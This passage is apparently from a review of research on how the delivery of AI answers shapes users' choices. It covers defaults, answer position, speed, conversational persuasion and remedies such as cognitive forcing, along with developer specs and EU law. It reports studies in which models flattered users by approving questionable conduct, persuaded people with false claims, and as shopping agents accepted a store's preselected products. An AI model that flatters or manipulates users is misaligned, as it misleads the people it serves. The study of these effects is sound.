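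The comparison between search engines and AI models has limits. Google users had years of experience with Google, while many people have only a vague idea of how AI models differ, so they may be more likely to keep a default model. The experiment also measured which search engine people used, not what they came to believe from its results. Two models' answers also differ more than the results of two search engines, which often include many of the same pages.

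### The rules that developers write down

OpenAI's Model Spec and a similar document from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, cover default answers in some detail, including who may change them. They contain much less about settings such as memory or the preselected model.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. The top level contains rules that nobody can switch off by asking. The levels below it are, in order, rules that OpenAI may vary between its own products, instructions from businesses that build on its models, instructions from users, and guidelines, which a hint can override. A business that runs a homework tool can therefore tell the model not to give full answers, and a pupil can't override that instruction.

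Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. It calls these businesses *operators*. Operators can adjust or restrict Claude's defaults within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can adjust them further within limits that the operator sets. For example, a user can ask for blunter feedback. Claude should be more careful about requests to loosen a default than requests to tighten one, and operators can't use Claude against users' basic interests.

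Most users of a company's chatbot never see the instructions the company gave it. Behaviour that seems natural to the assistant may be a default that Anthropic or OpenAI chose, a setting that a shop or bank chose instead, or a habit from training that nobody chose. Even users who know they can ask for something different have to guess the current setting.

The two companies also address influence on many people at once, in somewhat different ways. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and counts selective emphasis and omitting relevant viewpoints as steering. It also commits not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life, a commitment that mainly concerns deliberate misuse.

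Anthropic warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views or making their thinking less independent could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, so consistent mistakes add up. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinion. For some requests, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best across all of them.

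It is sensible to treat a default output as a policy, but this works best for choices that the model or its developer can recognise. GPT-4o's history summaries contained no false statements or opinions, and each one would probably have looked balanced to someone checking it. Researchers detected the lean only by comparing the opinions of hundreds of readers.

Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. Both companies discourage flattery in these documents, yet The Decoder reports examples from the study of personal advice in which GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude approved of questionable conduct. Those models are older than Anthropic's constitution, so the examples aren't evidence of whether it works.

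### Agents that accept a website's default

When an assistant shops on someone's behalf, it encounters defaults that other companies have set. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, from September 2026, tested how agents respond to such defaults. The researchers built a simulated online grocery store and sent in 3,600 AI agents, which ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories, such as tomatoes, milk and pasta.

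For some agents, the store preselected one product in each category. For others, it marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction. A third group saw neither. Half the agents in each group had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high. The table shows how often they chose the product that the store was promoting:

| What the store did | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
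| Nothing | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected a product | 92% | 86% |
| Marked a product as having the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The researchers promoted each product to half of the agents, so any preference for one product cancelled out, and the 50% in the first row doesn't mean that the agents chose at random. This design also allows a comparison with the human experiments on opt-in and opt-out forms. Without reasoning, agents chose a product 92% of the time when it was preselected and, on average, 8% of the time when its rival was. This 84-point gap compares with an average of about 27 points in the human studies. High reasoning reduced the gap to 72 points.

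Buying tomatoes matters much less than joining a pension, so the two kinds of study aren't closely matched. But the researchers report that the agents were also more responsive than the people in the original version of this experiment, which used a similar store.

Reasoning reduced the share of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents that kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had a visible effect. The reduction was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheaper model. In general, preselection affected small models more than large ones, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and call it tentative.

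Reasoning had the opposite effect on the satisfaction label, which agents followed slightly more often when they reasoned. The researchers count this as being swayed too, but it is less clearly a mistake than keeping a preselected product, because customer satisfaction is a reason to prefer one carton of milk to another and the agents had little other information. The label would be a problem if a shop could put it on any product it wanted to promote.

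The user in the experiment said they were planning a meal for friends and told the agent to select "your preferred product in each category", without mentioning price, diet or brand. Because the user gave no such criteria, keeping the preselected tomatoes did them little harm. An agent told to buy the cheapest option might ignore the preselection entirely, but the experiment didn't test that.

Many people will give an agent instructions as vague as these. They won't see the page, so they can't notice that a box was already ticked, and the shop's default can become their purchase without anyone having decided against the alternative. Whether the agent keeps the default may depend on its reasoning level, a setting that the company running the agent often chooses. A lower level is usually cheaper to run.

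## Separating the effect of delivery from the effect of content

When people call the influence of delivery distinct from that of content, they could be making any of three claims:

- The effect remains when the words stay the same.
- The delivery gives the user no information about the right answer.
- The user doesn't notice the influence.

One of these can be true without the others. In the card game described earlier, preselecting red or black influenced players without changing the words of either option. But the default also carried information, because the person who set it had a hint that was usually right. Players seem to have known they were using this information, since they relied on it less when that person had a reason to mislead them. Any default that people read as advice works much the same way.

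The content of an assistant's output can also influence users without their noticing, regardless of how it is delivered. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), some participants wanted a letter cancelling an arrangement, but the assistant wrote one that only suspended it. Of these participants, 75% sent the letter. Most of those who sent it may have decided that a suspension was enough, but 11 still said they wanted to cancel.

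| Influence | Remains with the same words | Carries no information | Goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default set by someone with a hint | Yes | No | No |
| An answer that appears all at once on compar:IA | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A suspension letter in place of a cancellation | No | No | By some people |

The speed of a compar:IA answer carried no information because the software chose at random which answers to replay. Voters probably didn't notice that speed influenced them, since they often complained that the replayed answers were incomplete.

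Researchers need a separate test for each claim. They can show everyone the same text to test whether an effect depends on the words. To test whether people are responding to information, they can assign the delivery at random and tell people so, as with the savings rates in Afghanistan.

Asking people whether they noticed an influence is a weak test, because they may not know. A better test is to make some of them aware of the influence and see what changes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some people a warning before they talked to an AI that tried to change their minds. The warning helped protect them against persuasion, whereas the warnings in the autocomplete experiments did not help.

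Two experiments show why it matters whether a cue carries information. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written political messages, which moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but messages labelled as AI-written were only about 1 point less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could be due to chance. The label told people little about whether the argument was sound. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were harder to persuade when they were told that the model was politically biased, which is a reason to doubt its arguments.

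### Four groups instead of two

Suppose a council asks residents to comment on a proposed cycle lane, and an AI assistant offers each of them a paragraph to use. Researchers write one neutral paragraph and one that favours the lane. Some residents see the paragraph beside an empty comment box. Others find the same paragraph already in the box, where it stays unless they edit it. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the lane from 1 to 5. The results are invented:

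| | Plain delivery: beside the box | Default delivery: in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Slanted text | 3.2 | 3.45 |

The slanted content alone adds 0.2 points, and the default delivery alone adds nothing. Together they add 0.45, which is 0.25 more than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this extra amount an *interaction*:

interaction = (3.45 − 3.2) − (3.0 − 3.0) = 0.25

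Comparing only the slanted default with the neutral text beside the box would show the full 0.45 difference, but not how much of it came from delivery and how much from content. Testing only the slanted text would show that the default adds 0.25, but not that this effect disappears when the text is neutral.

Even with data from all four groups, it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the 0.45-point effect to delivery. Moving the paragraph out of the box would remove 0.25 points, and making the text neutral would remove all 0.45. These reductions add up to 0.70, more than the whole effect, because both include the part that occurs only when the text is slanted and appears by default.

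Interactions also take large samples to detect. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, researchers need about 500 people in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.25. For an interaction of 0.1, they would need about 12,500 in total. Many experiments on AI delivery are far smaller, so there may be an interaction even when they don't detect one.

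### Delivery that amplifies and delivery that pushes

In the cycle lane example, the default *amplifies* whatever the text says. Delivery can instead be *directional*, which means that it pushes people the same way regardless of the text. A comment form with "I support the lane" already ticked might do this. To tell the two apart, researchers can add a paragraph that opposes the lane:

| Text | Plain delivery | Amplifying default | Directional default |
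|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the lane | 2.8 | 2.55 | 3.05 |
| Neutral | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| Favours the lane | 3.2 | 3.45 | 3.45 |

The bottom row is the same for both kinds of default, so an experiment that used only the favourable text couldn't distinguish them. A developer can solve the problem by writing a balanced paragraph if the default amplifies, but if it is directional, people will still move towards supporting the lane however balanced the paragraph is.

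The search experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to this design, with summaries of benefits and harms in place of a neutral text. Moving the summary to the top raised attitudes by 0.145 points for benefits and lowered them by 0.255 for harms. Half the sum of these two shifts measures amplification, and half the difference measures any push in one direction:

amplifying effect = (0.145 + 0.255) ÷ 2 = 0.20

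directional effect = (0.145 − 0.255) ÷ 2 = −0.055

The directional effect is small enough to be due to chance, so the top position seems to have strengthened the summary's effect, whatever the summary said. Xu and colleagues' averages imply that a summary in the middle of the page moved attitudes by about 0.3 points compared with no summary, and one at the top moved them by about 0.5. These estimates are rough, but they are similar to the invented results for the cycle lane.

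Other forms of delivery described earlier seem to do more to push people towards a particular choice. A preselected carton of milk gains buyers whatever its description says. The shift towards saying "yes" among people who got AI recommendations would be another example if it happened regardless of what the AI recommended.

### How much the content does

The best evidence that content accounts for most of the effect comes from experiments on political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, using different strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the person's morals. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

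Giving facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call *information density*. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between the experiment's conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

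Delivery had little chance to explain the other 56%, because nearly everyone read the arguments in the same kind of chat. The models, strategies and training did vary, but these all change the words. The experiment therefore shows that information matters more than most other features of the content, but not that content matters more than delivery. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims directly, so conversations with more claims may have been more persuasive partly for other reasons.

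Experiments that take the facts away give stronger evidence. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4 in eight different versions. The AI still reduced belief in the theories when people knew that it aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it kept its answers concise. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without any counterevidence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before elections in Canada and Poland, barring the AI from using facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

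How people perceive the source seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* found no sign that the AI became less persuasive when the researchers described it as an expert or made it sound more human.

### Fast, long answers full of claims

The effects of speed and length are harder to separate from the effect of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, the AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

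The AI normally answered in under a second, with messages averaging 294 words. In a further experiment, the researchers made it write at about the debaters' length and speed, with 55-word messages after a 92-second wait. The AI lost 4.2 points and was no more persuasive than debaters who had since trained against it.

The researchers think the AI lost its advantage because it could no longer fit in as many claims. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, so false claims apparently persuaded people too.

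This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed length and delay together. Some of the 4.2 points may come from the wait, since slow replies can put people off. Very fast, long messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. An experiment that gave different people short or long messages, each delivered either quickly or slowly, would separate the two effects. If long messages kept their advantage despite a 92-second wait, the information in them would probably be responsible.

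### Conversation or a fixed message

Conversation looks like a form of delivery, and it can be more persuasive than a fixed text. In the experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's written message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive with both models.

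But conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the model had time to make more arguments. Extra claims may not explain the whole gap. At 0.30 points per claim, a gap of 2.9 points would take about ten extra claims, and the average conversation in the research had only 5.6 in total. Conversation may also help because the model can respond to a person's particular objections, which is also a difference in content.

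*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) kept the main arguments more alike. In two experiments, each with more than 1,800 Americans, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a single message, and others had a six-turn conversation. One-sentence summaries of each person's messages showed that the core arguments largely overlapped. Every approach moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation had no clear advantage, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

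This fits the idea that conversation persuades mainly by adding content, but another result from the same experiments fits it badly. In some conversations, the AI conducted a *motivational interview*, in which it offered no arguments and asked people about their own reasons for changing their minds. This persuaded people about as well as arguing with them did. People can apparently persuade themselves with arguments that the AI never wrote, as users of a writing assistant may also do when they develop its suggestions.

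*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. But the analysis covered few studies, and changing the model or the conversation format changes both what people read and how they read it, so the results don't separate the effect of delivery from the effect of content.

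### Changing minds and changing actions

Information may affect people's actions less than their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies worked best, with a gain of 23.7 points.

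The strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most petition signatures, though with only eight strategies the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation. The researchers suggest that information persuades people who disagree, while getting signatures mostly requires prompting existing supporters to act.

These results limit the case for information but not necessarily for content, since the other strategies also worked through words. For example, some helped people plan when to act, and others asked for a small commitment before a larger one.

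All of these models had instructions to persuade, which may make content look more important than it usually is. A typical assistant's answer about a washing machine has fewer arguments and a weaker slant. Position or timing could account for a larger share of the answer's influence, even if the total influence is much smaller.

### Other explanations for a difference

Experiments on delivery often compare texts that are similar but not identical. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport. People got them in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game, and the software checked that every fact appeared. The sentences around the facts still differed, and the chatbot could respond to what each person typed. For single answers, researchers can avoid these differences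 by showing the same stored text in both forms, as in the compar:IA comparison. For conversations, they can show one person's transcript to someone else, but the reader then gets answers to another person's questions.

Exposure time can differ too. The chats and games in that experiment could run for up to 25 minutes, much longer than most people need to read a short essay. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) handled this better by keeping every conversation between 2.5 and 4 minutes. It compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one that differed only in its hidden instructions. A third group had no conversation, so comparing it with the others still mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of spending time on the question.

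Fixing the reading time can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If a summary at the top of a page is more influential because more people read it, making everyone read it for a minute will hide that. It would be best to run the experiment with and without a fixed reading time. The difference between the two results would show how much of the effect comes from attention.

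Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Nature Asia (2025) points out that people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The two-by-two design gives some protection, because people who read the same slanted paragraph can guess its purpose equally well whether it is beside the comment box or in it, unless putting it in the box makes the purpose more obvious. Researchers get more protection by measuring real choices or by using a later survey that appears unrelated.

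In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but such answers could still account for some of the other 11.

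Relying on people's own reports of influence is another weakness. Alavi and colleagues asked participants whether the experience had made the topic more important to them, and 79% of the chatbot group said it had, compared with 29% of those who read an essay. But people may be bad at judging how much they have changed. Those who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, yet they scored higher on a quiz a day later. Each group had only about 14 people, so the exact figures mean little. Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by comparing what randomly assigned groups do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for example, measured actual decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger.

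Most experiments on AI delivery measure its influence within minutes. In the persuasion studies, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o about politics remained a month later. The effect of delivery could fade at a different rate from the effect of content. To find out, researchers would have to contact all four groups again and recalculate the interaction. In the cycle lane example, suppose that after a month both groups with neutral text still average 3.0 and both groups with slanted text average 3.1. Half of the effect of the content has survived, and the effect of the default has gone. If the interaction had instead shrunk from 0.25 to 0.1, an experiment with 2,000 people would probably not detect it.

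## Reducing the influence, and judging when it is acceptable

Developers can weaken the influence of an AI answer without changing its wording. They can ask people to form their own judgement before they see the answer, make them wait, remove the default, show several answers or explain why a default exists. Each of these methods has a drawback, usually that it takes more time, and some lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

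### Judging before seeing the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a decision so that people have to stop and think, as a checklist does for a surgeon. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 Americans. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

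Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Those with cognitive forcing either answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
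| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but barely changed it overall, so it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the figures imply that people were correct about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time, though that threshold is only a rough estimate.

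The three kinds of forcing didn't differ detectably, so the experiment isn't evidence that answering first works better than pressing a button or waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. On the whole task, including the replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

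Later results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when an AI asked people reflective questions, they became better at judging when to follow it, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

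In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. In the abstract, the researchers recommend the questions about assumptions, but the results are weak support for adding them. People who got these questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got the "what if" questions, though no group differed clearly from people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than the group without questions.

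### Having enough time to think first

Working alone first helps only if people have time to do it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 Americans a set of conflicting documents about a local issue and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use an AI at different points. A higher score means more and better arguments:

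| AI available | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes for the task, those who had to wait for the AI did clearly worse than those who had it from the start. When they had 30 minutes, those who had to wait did better, although the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. Among the people with 30 minutes, those who got the AI at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. So an assistant that makes everyone think before it helps could be useful to someone planning a speech for next month but harm someone who has to give one in ten minutes.

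Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of making a chatbot demand more of its users. In one, people had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. The 24 participants rated their sense of ownership of the resulting paragraph at about 3 out of 5, compared with 2 for an ordinary chatbot. But their memory of what they had written didn't clearly improve, and the task took longer than writing without AI.

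People also found ways around the demands. When another version required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant padded theirs with strings of repeated letters. Chen and Gero didn't test whether any of the six designs helped people catch wrong answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that experiments in which everyone answers before seeing advice already include a form of cognitive forcing, because participants have to think about the question first. People using an assistant at home can skip that step, so these experiments may underestimate how much people rely on AI in ordinary use.

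### Keeping the two judgements apart

An organisation can go further and never show people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* proposes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. In a simulation using more than 41,000 existing human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

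The main reason was that people ignored too much good advice. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it in 71% of such cases. The method caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected a wrong answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

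The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital might have the staff for that, but someone asking a chatbot about a rash has no second person to consult.

### Adding a delay

A pause before an answer appears gives people time to form their own view, but Tan and colleagues found that it can also make the answer seem more thoughtful. If the pause comes after the answer appears, people have time to check it.

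*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested delays that depended on how much people trusted the AI. When their trust was above 8 out of 10, the software made them wait 10 seconds after seeing a recommendation before they could decide. This reduced how often they followed wrong advice. When their trust was below 5, the software showed "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the recommendation. This was meant to get them to accept more of the correct advice, but it didn't.

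Pausing only when trust is high spares people some waiting, but a product would have to estimate each user's trust or keep asking about it. Delays can also get in the user's way. Chen and Gero hid the chatbot's text and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time, which one participant called "a waste of time".

### Making people choose

In an *active choice*, no option is preselected and people have to pick one. This removes the default effect, but even people who would have been happy with the default have to choose.

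Active choice may change less than its supporters hope. The review *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* reports that people without a default tend to choose more like people given the default the designer opposes than like people given the one the designer wants. The organ donation experiment described earlier had the opposite result. Developers can't assume that either pattern will apply to an AI setting.

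Requiring people to choose also doesn't help them know which option suits them. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) points out that when opting out of a default is easy but learning about the alternatives is hard, people may opt out without knowing whether they will be better off. In American pension plans, about 60% of employees opted out of a default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of a default of saving 3%. The paper argues that many of them had only a vague sense that the default was wrong for them. The same could happen to new users who have to choose an AI model before they have tried any.

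### Showing several answers

Showing several answers gives people something to compare, but there is little evidence that it reduces reliance. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), showing several responses from the same model had no detectable effect on how participants perceived the system. Participants used the responses to check for consistency, but one wondered what would happen if the model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one. Another took disagreement between the answers as a sign that the system knew more.

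An assistant could instead give the evidence for and against each option without recommending any, an approach that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits to Tim Miller. Benk and Miller tested a similar, hypothesis-driven kind of help, and people decided more slowly with it than with a plain recommendation. Listing options also doesn't remove the influence of position, because one of them still has to come first.

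### Announcing the default

In most experiments, telling people about a default does not weaken its effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with hidden ones. If anything, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more. Defaults accounted for 88% of the effects. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so the result is less certain for real products.

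People who read defaults as advice may find them more persuasive when they know who is giving the advice. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which students imagined choosing courses when some were already selected. The default had more effect when students learned that the university administration had selected those courses. Disclosing a self-interested reason for a default, such as saving the company money, should reduce its effect.

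*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) questions the methods behind the usual conclusion that disclosing a default makes no difference. For example, a participant who skims past a notice hasn't really had the default disclosed to them. Users may likewise stop paying attention to a permanent notice in a chat window.

So disclosure is a weak way to reduce influence, as the failure of warnings about biased writing suggestions also indicates, but it can make a default more acceptable. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, people were considerably more willing to accept a climate-friendly grocery cart filled in advance if the shop told customers about it. Designers also have little excuse for hiding a default that works just as well when people know about it.

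### Is it wrong to influence people this way?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends defaults in *Deciding by Default* (2013). Something has to happen when people do nothing, so designers often can't avoid setting a default. Defaults also save people's time and attention for choices that matter more to them. Someone who wants a quick dinner recipe doesn't want to answer questions first about units of measurement and how many steps to show.

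Most settings need some default, but that doesn't justify any particular default or making it hard to change. X had to start with data sharing either on or off, but it could have let users turn it off in fewer than five steps.

Critics object that defaults can bypass people's judgement. If a user keeps a setting because they never learned it existed, or because changing it takes too long, keeping it is poor evidence that they want it. This objection is serious for hidden settings and deliberate obstacles, but weaker for a default that people recognise as a recommendation and can easily reject, because they are still using their judgement.

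Asking people whether they feel free won't show whether a default is acceptable. In an experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people would choose it. Making one option harder to select also changed people's choices, yet they felt slightly more in control with that design. The experiment steered people towards privacy, which many would welcome, but a company could use the same methods to steer them away from it.

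### Preference or mistake

When nearly everyone keeps a default, they may be sensibly avoiding the nuisance of changing it, or they may be making a mistake. Goldin and Reck (2020) prove in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that the best policies for these two cases can be opposites.

In their model, people behave as if leaving the default had a cost, γ. A person leaves only if

value of their favourite option − value of the default > γ

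Their welfare is then

value of the option they get − π × γ (if they leave the default)

Here π is the share of the apparent cost that makes the person worse off. If leaving the default means an hour of tedious paperwork, π is 1. If the person never thought about leaving, π is 0. If the person overestimates the paperwork, π is somewhere in between.

Take an invented assistant with 100 users, of whom 60 prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. Getting the preferred length is worth 3 points to each user, and γ is 4. If short answers are the default, nobody switches, because 3 is less than 4. The 40 people who wanted detail lose 3 points each, or 120 in total. If the assistant makes everyone choose, they all get what they want but pay whatever part of the cost is real:

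| Share of the cost that is real (π) | Total loss with a short default | Total loss if everyone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 |
| 10% | 120 | 40 |
| 30% | 120 | 120 |
| 100% | 120 | 400 |

It is better to make people choose below 30% and to set the default that suits the most people above that. But users keep the default in every row, so a developer can't find the right policy by counting how many people change the setting.

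Goldin and Reck applied the model to an American company's pension plan. The threshold was about $160 for the typical employee, or 8% of the apparent cost, which implies that employees acted as if leaving the default cost about $2,000. If the real cost of leaving the default was under $160, the company should have got employees to choose for themselves. Otherwise, the best default was the contribution rate that earned the most matching money from the employer, because the fewest people would leave it.

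Making people choose is less attractive if they choose badly. If employees tend to save too little even when they think about it, a higher default savings rate is better.

Experiments on why people keep defaults can narrow the range of π but can't settle its value. Even if researchers establish that users leave a privacy setting alone because they don't want to think about it, someone still has to judge whether thinking about it would make those users worse off. This judgement matters less for a developer who has already decided against making people choose. Earlier research on pensions found that the best default was much the same under several explanations of people's behaviour, and Goldin and Reck argue that this was because those studies mostly left active choice out of the comparison.

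### How to choose a default

Once a developer has decided to set a default, they still have to pick one. Four rules would lead to different answers to a request for "a quick dinner recipe":

| Rule | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Give what most people would actively choose | A popular dish, such as chicken pasta |
| Stay neutral | Several kinds of dish in random order, with no recommendation |
| Be morally cautious | A plant-based dish, with an offer of a version with meat |
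| Personalize | Something like the dishes this user has cooked before |

Choosing the default that most users prefer limits the number of people who have to change it, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe as the traditional aim of default rules in law. The main weakness of this approach is that it ignores how much each person has at stake. For example, the safety of someone with a peanut allergy matters more than the preference of other users, even if most of them would slightly prefer peanuts in their noodles. Existing defaults can also shape what the majority wants. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* cites evidence that a default's effect can last after the default is removed, perhaps because people get used to what they were given.

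Neutrality is appealing for contested political questions, where an assistant can explain several positions and leave the decision to the user. But it is often impossible. For example, a list of suggested dishes has to include some and leave out others, and each recipe either contains meat or doesn't.

Advocates of moral caution want assistants to avoid defaults that may cause serious harm, even when people disagree about how bad the harm is. For example, an assistant could suggest plant-based recipes by default because of the effects of meat production on animals and the climate, while explaining why and letting users ask for something else. This rule takes account of those who are affected by a choice but don't make it. The majority rule leaves them out, as does Goldin and Reck's model, which adds up only the welfare of the people choosing.

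The main weakness of moral caution is that someone has to decide which harms count. Advocates suggest relying on the views of ethicists, but ethicists disagree, and someone would have to choose which ones to consult. A government could also steer people away from criticising it and call this caution. Being open about the influence and making it easy to opt out reduce this risk but don't remove it.

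Personalized defaults could suit more people than a single default, without asking them to choose each time. But an assistant has to infer what people want from their past behavior, which earlier defaults may have influenced. Someone who cooks the chicken dishes an assistant suggests will appear to prefer chicken. Personalization also requires the company to keep data about its users, and makes a slant harder to detect because everyone sees something different.

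For choices that mostly affect the user, such as answer length, it seems reasonable to start with what most people want and adjust when a user asks. When a default could seriously harm others, popularity alone isn't enough reason to choose it.

### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be either the aim of the technique or its effect.

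Few of the defaults discussed here would meet all these conditions. An assistant that leads someone to spend an extra euro on a T-shirt has probably not caused significant harm, even if it does the same to millions of people. A hidden technique that pushed people into ruinous loans would meet the conditions much more clearly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with automation bias, but only in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or override that output. Awareness may not be enough, since most warnings have helped little. The article doesn't require overseers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

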